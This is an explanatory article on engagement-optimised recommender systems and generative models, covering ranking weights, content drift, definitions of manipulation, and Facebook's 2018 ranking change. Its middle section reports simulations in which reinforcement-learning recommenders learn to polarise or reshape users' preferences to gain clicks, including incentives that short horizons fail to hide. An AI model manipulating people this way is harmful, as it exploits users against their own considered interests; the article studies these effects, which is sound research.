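# Manipulative content drift from engagement optimisation in recommender systems and generative agents

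## How engagement optimisation works and how content can drift

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a social media feed or the films on a Netflix home page. Most large social platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares, watch time and return visits. Developers can now also train language models on these signals, so that the models generate whatever content gets reactions instead of selecting from existing posts.

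Critics of both practices worry that polarising, deceptive or manipulative material draws more reactions than its value to readers justifies, and that a system optimised for reactions will move towards such material even if nobody intends it. This worry is plausible but combines several claims. Whether it holds depends on how reactions determine the ranking, who or what changes in response, and where one draws the line between manipulation and content that people simply like.

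### How a platform builds a feed

A platform holds too many posts to score them all when a user opens the app, so it first runs a quick, rough search that cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). X, formerly Twitter, draws candidates for its For You feed from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by other accounts that a similarity search matches to the user's past engagement. It then filters out duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. X (2026) describes these steps in the notes to its published code.

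For every remaining candidate, a machine-learned model estimates how likely this user is to react in each of several ways. It does so largely from behaviour: how people with a similar record reacted to similar posts. X lists fifteen such reactions. Likes, replies, reposts and time spent looking at a post are among them, and so are blocking the author and reporting the post. A simple formula then combines the estimates:

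**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)**

The weights set how much each reaction counts. X gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The system sorts the candidates by score, makes some adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the screen, and shows the top of the list. The platform adds what the user does next to the behavioural data it uses to train later versions of the prediction model.

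An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Post A is a pleasant photograph and post B is a hostile remark about a political opponent.

| | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score, all weights 1 | Score, weights 1, 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, the two posts tie. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, and a reshare five times as much, the hostile post scores nearly three times as high as the other. Hostile posts happen to draw comments, so a defensible decision to value comments more than likes promotes them even though no engineer decided to promote hostility.

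The same formula can also rank the photograph above the hostile remark. If the platform adds a predicted report with a weight of −30, and the probability of a report is 0.001 for the photograph and 0.02 for the hostile remark, post A now scores 0.22 and post B 0.09. Whether engagement-based ranking favours hostile material therefore depends on the weights and on how people behave.

Real weights have been more lopsided than the invented ones. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author then answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Facebook has also weighted comments and reshares far above likes. However, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI points out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X left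 out information about the training data and the final model, and without it an outsider cannot work out which posts would score high.

### Three routes by which content drifts

Content drift is a measurable change in what a system shows or writes as its operators optimise it, compared with the same system before optimisation or with a neutral baseline. It can happen because the system selects different content, authors or models write differently, or users change. Evidence for one of these causes often does not support the others.

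In selection, the pool of posts stays the same but the system shows a different part of it, as with posts A and B. To detect this, a researcher needs to compare the engagement-based feed with a baseline for the same user at the same moment, usually a reverse-chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first). Without that baseline, a hostile feed may only reflect whom the user chose to follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives YouTube as a cautionary case. Many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often got there through subscriptions and links from other sites.

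Even a comparison with a good baseline has two limitations. Users may prefer the angrier posts from accounts they follow but have no way to select them, so researchers also have to ask users what they prefer. Platforms also use more than engagement predictions to rank posts. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), drawing on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms, including scores for post quality. A comparison with a chronological feed therefore measures the combined effect of all these terms. If the ranked feed is cleaner, the quality scores may be the reason.

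Authors respond to what a feed spreads, which can change the content available for it to rank. Until 2012 YouTube ranked by click-through rate, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. In a passage on Fox News, Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who said that the team deliberately posted divisive content because it drew comments. An ordinary platform experiment cannot detect such changes, because it assigns only some viewers to a new ranking while authors go on writing for both groups. The long-running experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe measured effects on viewers only. To detect changes in what authors produce, researchers have to study the authors, either by following the same accounts before and after a change in ranking or by randomly assigning authors to different kinds of feedback.

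The test is much simpler with a language model. A researcher gives the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples or rewards) and compares the answers. Nothing else has changed, so any systematic difference must come from the training.

Content can also drift because users change. Their tastes, habits or opinions may shift with what they see, and the system's next predictions will fit those changes. A system that optimises over long periods could even gain by causing such shifts. This is the hardest route to establish. A rise in clicks on hostile posts is not enough evidence, because the system may only have become better at finding what people already liked. A convincing test would assign people at random to different feeds for some weeks or months and then measure them outside the feed, with a survey or by showing both groups the same posts.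 Even this misses effects that spread between people. If the group with the new feed influences the group without it, the difference between them shrinks while the real effect grows.

Retraining links the different routes by which content drifts. Users comment on a hostile post, the model learns to predict those comments, creators notice what spreads and write more of it, and users come to expect such posts as they become more common. Anyone who studies only the end state of a platform will struggle to tell the routes apart.

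### What counts as manipulation

Drift is a neutral term, since a feed can drift towards gardening videos. The claim that optimisation produces manipulation is stronger. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they could accept on reflection.

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts with getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do, which alone would also cover honest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists familiar tactics: making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours, nagging, threatening to sulk, and heightening a fear to change a decision. The most influential account, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats all manipulation as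 trickery, an attempt to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken or inappropriate. This fits inflated fear well but nagging less well, because nagging need not deceive anyone. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure, or as influence that bypasses reason.

The trickery account is also difficult to apply to recommender systems because it refers to what the manipulator thinks, and a sorting formula has no view about which fears are excessive. A definition based on how the influence works avoids this problem. It can apply to a post, a feed or a chatbot's answer without proof of intention, though it doesn't settle who is to blame.

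Persuasion differs from manipulation in that it still works when the person sees how it was done. If a doctor convinces a patient to take a vaccine by describing the risks of the disease, the patient can learn exactly how the doctor did it and remain convinced. Influence is suspect if it would fail once the person saw how it worked. Popularity can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because a count of reactions doesn't show how a post earned them. Manipulative content is also not the same as content that users would reject on reflection. People can regret an evening of harmless videos that deceived no one, and they may sincerely cherish a false story about an election.

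A true news report might reveal that a water company knew its pipes were poisoning a town and kept quiet. Readers would be furious and share it. This is not manipulation under the definition above, because the facts justify the anger and readers would stand by it later. It would be manipulation if the headline implied that every water company does this, or if the story omitted that the company replaced the pipes years ago. Manipulation is harder to detect when every story is accurate. If a feed picks out twenty accurate stories about crimes by members of one ethnic group, a reader may conclude that the group commits most crimes, which none of the stories claimed. The selection is what misleads the reader, so an auditor who checks posts one at a time will not find the problem.

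A cliffhanger at the end of a television episode exploits viewers' discomfort with an unanswered question and gives them no reason to keep watching. Yet viewers know the device, and most like it enough that a thriller without it would disappoint them. Because they approve of it on reflection, it seems wrong to call the ordinary cliffhanger manipulative. That approval has limits. A video that promises an answer "at the end" and never delivers one is deceptive. A service that automatically starts the next episode for a viewer who had meant to stop exploits the same discomfort against the viewer's own decision. Reasonable people will disagree about cases that fall between these and the ordinary cliffhanger, and the answer may differ from one viewer to the next. A test that labels content from the text alone will get some of these cases wrong, because the text doesn't contain all the relevant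 facts or the viewer's considered opinion.

### Why engagement and welfare can part

Both hard cases depended on what people want on reflection, but a platform mostly observes their behaviour. Revealed preferences are what users' behaviour suggests they want, while stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. An engagement-based feed relies on revealed preferences.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured both kinds of preference in young adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact as they normally would. They also divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. Participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. This measure is fairly sensitive, since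 a single tap out of curiosity may be enough to register a gap.

Stated preferences also have problems, and the results depend on how people are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When they specified their wishes through a structured manual procedure instead, they preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

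Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer the clearest theory of why the two kinds of preference diverge. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. They assume that the platform wants only to make users happy, so greed does not explain the result.

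The model divides each user into two systems. "System 2" is reflective, and the authors treat its preferences as the user's real ones. While interested, it gains an average value *v* from each post, and it stays interested after each post with probability *q*. The user could instead spend the time each post takes on something worth *W*. "System 1" is impulsive. With probability *p*, called moreishness, a post hooks System 1 and the user continues to the next post without considering whether to leave.

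A session then has two phases. While System 2 is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per post. After that the user stays only for as long as System 1 keeps hooking onto the next item, on average *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases gives

**expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

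and the user stays away altogether if the expected benefit is negative.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Let *v* be 3 and *W* be 1, and start with *q* at 0.5 and no moreishness (*p* = 0). The average session is two posts long and worth 4 to the user. If the platform finds material that holds the user's real interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.8, sessions grow to five posts and the benefit rises to 10. If it instead finds material that is only more moreish, raising *p* to 0.75 while *q* stays at 0.5, sessions also grow to five posts, but the benefit falls to 1. The platform records the same session length in both cases. If it then raises *p* to 0.8, sessions reach their maximum of six posts and the benefit falls to zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, which the authors call going "cold turkey".

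They also prove, more generally, that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold attention for longer while giving less value per post, like a string of long tutorials where one short one would have served. Moreishness is not always harmful. If the more gripping posts are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point. And if all the available content is what they call salad, meaning that none of it is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

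The model shows under what conditions engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do on any real platform. It assumes that users never change, so it leaves out habit. It also does not cover lies or hostility. It is a theory of overuse, and is relevant to manipulation only because moreish content exploits a weakness in users.

### The case for engagement as evidence of value

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, takes a more favourable view. Testifying in February 2026 in a trial over social media addiction, he defended the "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more", as Fortune (2026) reported. He described time spent as a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. He has an obvious interest in the matter,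 but there are other reasons to take the argument seriously. Nobody forces people to open an app, and it is somewhat high-handed to tell adults that they do not want what they choose every day. Behavioural data is also plentiful and takes no effort for users to provide, whereas surveys reach few users. At a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform said that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2.

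The best evidence on this side concerns return visits. Several platforms at the workshop reported that users they had assigned to chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the service and returned less often, and that this lasted for months or years. If people merely regretted using a feed, they should eventually stop coming back to it.

Lower-quality content can raise engagement at first and reduce it later. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, which mainly let clickbait and ad-filled pages back in. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and rose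 within three months. Results like these suggest that long-run engagement is fair evidence of value and short-run engagement is poor evidence. However, platforms typically decide whether to launch a change based on experiments lasting one or two weeks.

Even over the long run, return visits may not show that a feed is good for users or for other people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning shows only that a user values a visit at least as much as staying away. The feed could still be far worse than what the platform could offer. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. Return visits also don't measure harm to people who don't use the app. Someone who enjoys false stories about an election has no reason to leave, even though the stories harm others who live with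 the election's result.

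## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

If long-run engagement is better evidence of value than short-run engagement, a platform has good reason to optimise for it directly. The usual tool is reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a reward after each, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing what to show) to raise the total reward over a sequence of actions. In a recommender, the reward is normally a form of engagement, such as a click. The total can rise because the system finds posts that suit the user better, or because the user becomes easier to engage.

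### A ten-round example

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item in each of ten rounds. Neutral items get 0.5 clicks each on average. A polarising item in the first round gets only 0.4, because it puts the user off slightly. But it also makes the user more interested in partisan material, which then gets 0.7 clicks in each of the nine remaining rounds.

**neutral items throughout: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks**

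**polarising item first: 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7 clicks**

A learner that looks one step ahead picks the neutral item, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, but one that looks ten steps ahead picks the polarising item. It can learn to do this from records in which some users happened to see the polarising item and clicked more afterwards, without any instruction to polarise users.

Even a small effect on the user can be enough if it lasts. The polarising item loses 0.1 clicks in the first round, which is about 0.011 for each of the nine later rounds, so it increases total clicks if it lifts those rounds from 0.5 clicks each to anything above roughly 0.511. If the effect wears off after a round or two, it has to be much larger. Whether a real recommender faces such a trade-off therefore depends on how much posts change people and for how long, which the example assumes.

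### Incentives that a short horizon hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that keeping the learner short-sighted, an obvious precaution, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. With a recommender, the mix of users may change, for instance because moderate users leave, or the same users may develop different interests. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision warning changes its own data by preventing collisions. The incentive to cause a shift is "hidden" if the learner does not act on it, as with the one-step learner above.

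The researchers tested for hidden incentives with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. They set the agent to value only the current round, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate under this method. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores at each comparison, so their copies spread even though no learner was looking ahead. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the test in three of five runs without population-based training.

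Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. It assumes that users grow more interested in any topic they see in the top position and visit more often if the top article interests them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit their influence on users. The researchers' assumptions guaranteed some drift, but changing the training method increased it, even though the goal of accurate prediction stayed the same.

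Real platforms have something like this outer loop, because they use short experiments to choose between ranking models. Those experiments may select for effects on users beyond the model's own horizon. The toy experiments don't show that this happens on real platforms, but they do make a short horizon inside the model less reassuring.

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from changes it has caused. It worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news recommender. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tested another remedy in the same simulation. It scored each recommender as though users' preferences had stayed fixed or had developed under some default, such as random recommendations, so a recommender gained nothing by changing preferences. This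 slowed the drift but did not stop it, and accuracy fell only a little. The simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them their favourite topic narrows their tastes even with no incentive to do so. Random recommendations also caused some drift.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political posts. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences to get more engagement later. In their account, a system exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can observe what a real platform's recommender would have learned under that condition.

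The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Each right-wing post this user sees makes them more likely, on average, to click on left-wing posts, up to a ceiling of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. This rule is based, in very simplified form, on research in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarised.

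If the recommender showed the strong left user only left-wing posts, it would get about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring the user to the ceiling, showing those first and left-wing posts afterwards would get about 17.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system in this environment, and it learned such a strategy. It identified the user's side in roughly the first quarter of the session, mostly showed posts from the opposing side until about halfway, and then switched to the user's own side. It showed mainly centrist posts to the centrist, whom nothing in the simulation could polarise. Language models that target susceptible users have since shown a similar selectivity. The Q-learning system's strategy also carried over to users whose profiles were absent from training.

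A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The authors find this alarming, because the system kept converging on tampering even though tampering added little reward. It could also be good news, since a platform could give up tampering while losing almost no reward. The comparison is imperfect, though, because random recommendations include some from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarises users a little.

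### Penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that developers estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Developers train a model on logs of what past users saw and chose, and the model infers the preferences behind those choices. It then simulates how the preferences would develop under the new recommender. This requires developers to already know roughly how preferences translate into choices.

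They next compare the predicted change with a "safe shift", meaning a course of change that they trust not to be particularly harmful. They use two. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural preference shift, is how the same user would have changed with random recommendations, as a stand-in for having no recommender. During training they then judge the items that a user picks by all three sets of preferences:

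**score = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under random-feed preferences**

If the system has turned someone into a fan of material they would once have disliked, the first term is high and the others are low.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The columns show the total value of the items chosen over a session.

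| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system engaged users most and shifted their preferences into one small region. Judged by their original preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The one-step system shifted them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely fixed this for the long-horizon system, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but it is hard to imagine a platform accepting it voluntarily.

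These figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform can see. When the researchers used their learned user model instead, they overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon system's sum as 8.91 rather than 6.33, but it was still well below the penalised system's.

Choosing which preference shifts count as safe is more contentious than estimating the shifts. Initial preferences are easy to defend as a reference because they predate the system's influence, but using them means counting every new interest as damage. It can also trap people in their old views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Bob, who hates conspiracy theories until he has seen one. The first is worth −100 to him and each later one +100. A system that maximises his reactions as they occur will convert him if its horizon is longer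 than two rounds, while a system that respects his initial preferences won't show him any. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when he joins, the second system will show him nothing else, even if he would otherwise have grown out of them.

Random recommendations allow for change, but they also influence users, as Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed. If most posts on a platform are hostile, a random feed will be mostly hostile too, and the users it produces are an odd standard of safety. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that the random baseline is an approximation. Ideally, they would compare against a user who had access to all content and could take it all in.

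In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that a reference of this kind ignores which preferences users want to have. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A recommender that got him to like them would move him away from his initial preferences, and probably from those he would have with a random feed, but the change would benefit him. They suggest that systems ask users beforehand whether they would welcome a change, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. They admit that a system might then try to change which preferences users want to have, instead of changing the preferences themselves.

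No formula seems likely to settle this. The 2024 paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing. Bob's numbers would equally fit a man who hates exercise until he takes it up, and most people would judge that case differently. A large departure from a safe shift is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of harm, as the 2022 paper also suggests.

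### Evidence from deployed systems

All of these simulations assume how users change. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will have this property. The simulations are good evidence that a capable learner will exploit such an opportunity where one exists, but not that one exists on YouTube or Instagram. Real preferences may move less than simulated ones, and a real recommender chooses among millions of items, so the effect of one post on a user's clicks a month later may be too small to learn. Deployed rankers have also mostly predicted immediate reactions.

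This last point is becoming weaker, as companies now test longer horizons on very large numbers of people. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement learning policy with a one-step policy in a test with 40 million users of a video platform. Views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%, although the reinforcement learning policy optimised only for the current session. In late 2024, the Chinese video platform Kuaishou tested a longer horizon by giving 20% of users on its short-video feed a system that optimises the lasting relationship between a viewer and an author. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025).

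Pinterest has pursued the same goal by rewarding its recommenders for what users do later. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that, in a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, this raised clicks by 0.95% to 1.42% on posts that users had saved and later revisited. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports statistically significant gains in engagement from a broader system of delayed rewards, which Pinterest later tested on 1.5% of its home feed traffic for three to four weeks.

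These are all changes in behaviour, and better matching would explain them just as well as altered tastes. The gains in retention and revisits are also small, so the average user probably didn't change dramatically over a few weeks, though a few people could have changed a lot. But Kuaishou's engineers call even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant, so even a slight change in users could be worth keeping for a platform.

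A changed feed can easily be mistaken for a changed user, as a field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows. Users' behaviour shifted while a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The authors attribute this to the recommender's adaptation rather than to persuasion alone, and suggest that such campaigns can uncover preferences users already had. Few studies have measured preferences outside the feed, which could settle whether the users themselves changed, although there is some evidence that X's feed had lasting effects on its users.

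## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the 2020 election experiments

A ranking can change what authors post as well as what readers want. The fullest record of this comes from Facebook, which in January 2018 began to rebuild its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know the consequences mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. These "Facebook Papers" include memos, presentations and comment threads in which employees often disagreed. A statement in them shows what someone at Facebook believed, which may not have been true.

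### The aim and the weights

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts users would want to discuss with their friends and move those up the feed. His examples were a post from a friend seeking advice and a news article "prompting lots of discussion". The stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Mosseri also promised that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

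Mark Zuckerberg justified the change with research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He said he expected time on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the service. The motives are compatible, and one employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

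Facebook measured its success with a points system. Hagey and Horwitz and a CNN Business report carried by KVIA agree on the main values for early 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

To count as significant, an interaction had to contain at least five different words or similar units of text, or, for messages and shares, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The two reports disagree about replies to event invitations, which KVIA lists at 15 points.

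The company judged its feed by a metric made up of these points. The ranking formula contained much more, but the two were closely related. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 the ranking algorithm itself counted a reaction emoji as five likes and some replies as up to 30.

A BuzzFeed list about things that white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Under these weights, a comment attacking the post earned as much as one of the same length thanking its author. If all the comments had been significant, they would have earned 480,000 points, the same as 480,000 likes. If they had also all been exchanges between strangers, the multiplier would have cut this to 144,000.

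The change partly achieved its purpose. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but in tests in August 2018 the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. However, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down, even as the engagement the company had chosen to measure improved.

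### Publishers and parties respond

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018 to complain about the ranking change. He said that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was going viral while its posts about animals and self-care struggled, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti was not neutral, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a team of Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo that described "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content". They particularly blamed the heavy weighting of reshares, because misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

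Facebook researchers who visited several European countries wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. The team explicitly attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that, although they tried not to make them, "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to suit the platform.

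This is direct evidence of drift in production, because people who wrote the posts said that they had changed them and why. But the evidence is self-reported, and a party that has made its posts more negative has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm.

The evidence from Poland that negative posts became more successful after 2018 is stronger than the evidence that parties in general wrote more of them. The Washington Post commissioned an analysis of Polish parties' public posts from Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, and Stars and Stripes (2021) carried the article. Batorski found that widely shared posts were more often negative after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became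 more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski counted only official pages, though, and said that much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere.

Politics was also becoming angrier for other reasons. Pew Research Center (2018) found that the average number of comments on posts by members of the US Congress rose by more than 200% after the 2016 election, and that angry reactions overtook "love" reactions on those posts. Both happened before the MSI change. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

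Facebook was also changing other parts of its ranking at the time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists a demotion of "engagement bait" in December 2017 and a promotion of trusted news sources eight days after the MSI announcement. A comparison of Facebook before and after January 2018 therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes. The other changes may explain why not all divisive publishers benefited. The right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, far more than BuzzFeed or ABC News.

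It is also difficult to establish the ranking change's effects from public data. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) concludes only that it "seems possible" that the change doubled the total shares of local Republican parties' posts compared with those of local Democratic parties in early 2019. The shift began towards the end of 2018, many months after the announcement, and the researchers said its cause was hard to establish, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

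In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) tracked American users' engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement fell until the end of 2017, rose until early 2020 and then dropped abruptly. At both turning points, the gap between the sources that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened, and the average quality of those sources declined. The first turning point coincides with the MSI change, which fits the employees' fears. But the second coincides with an update that may have reduced the weight of reshares, which should have helped if reshares were the main problem. The pandemic and an election campaign also began around then, and Fraxanet and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of outside events.

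### Remedies inside Facebook

Several employees wanted to change how Facebook handled reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach viewers who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on a term called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score in a user's feed if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again.

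In early tests, weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, proposed extending it. According to her note of the meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is among the most revealing statements in the documents because it concerns a decision rather than an employee's opinion. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

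The treatment of the angry reaction has become better known. Facebook had introduced it in 2016 along with four other emojis, and gave all five the same weight. Merrill and Oremus trace how the weight of an angry reaction fell:

| Date | Value in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. A proposal that year would have given different emotions different weights, but managers dropped it at the last minute. A staff member wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, meaning that Facebook preferred not to judge between emotions. This caution had some merit, since another employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

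When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The lack of any drop in activity makes the earlier delay harder to defend. Public accounts of the finding did not include the size of the effect, though, and the emoji was probably a smaller part of the problem than the headlines suggested. According to a 2020 document, users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. They could make a large difference to a hostile political post, but had almost no effect on the feed as a whole. Comments were worth up to 30 points each, which gave people writing posts more reason to start an argument than angry reactions did.

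Demotions, the usual alternative to changing the weights, sometimes failed. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that the formula had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

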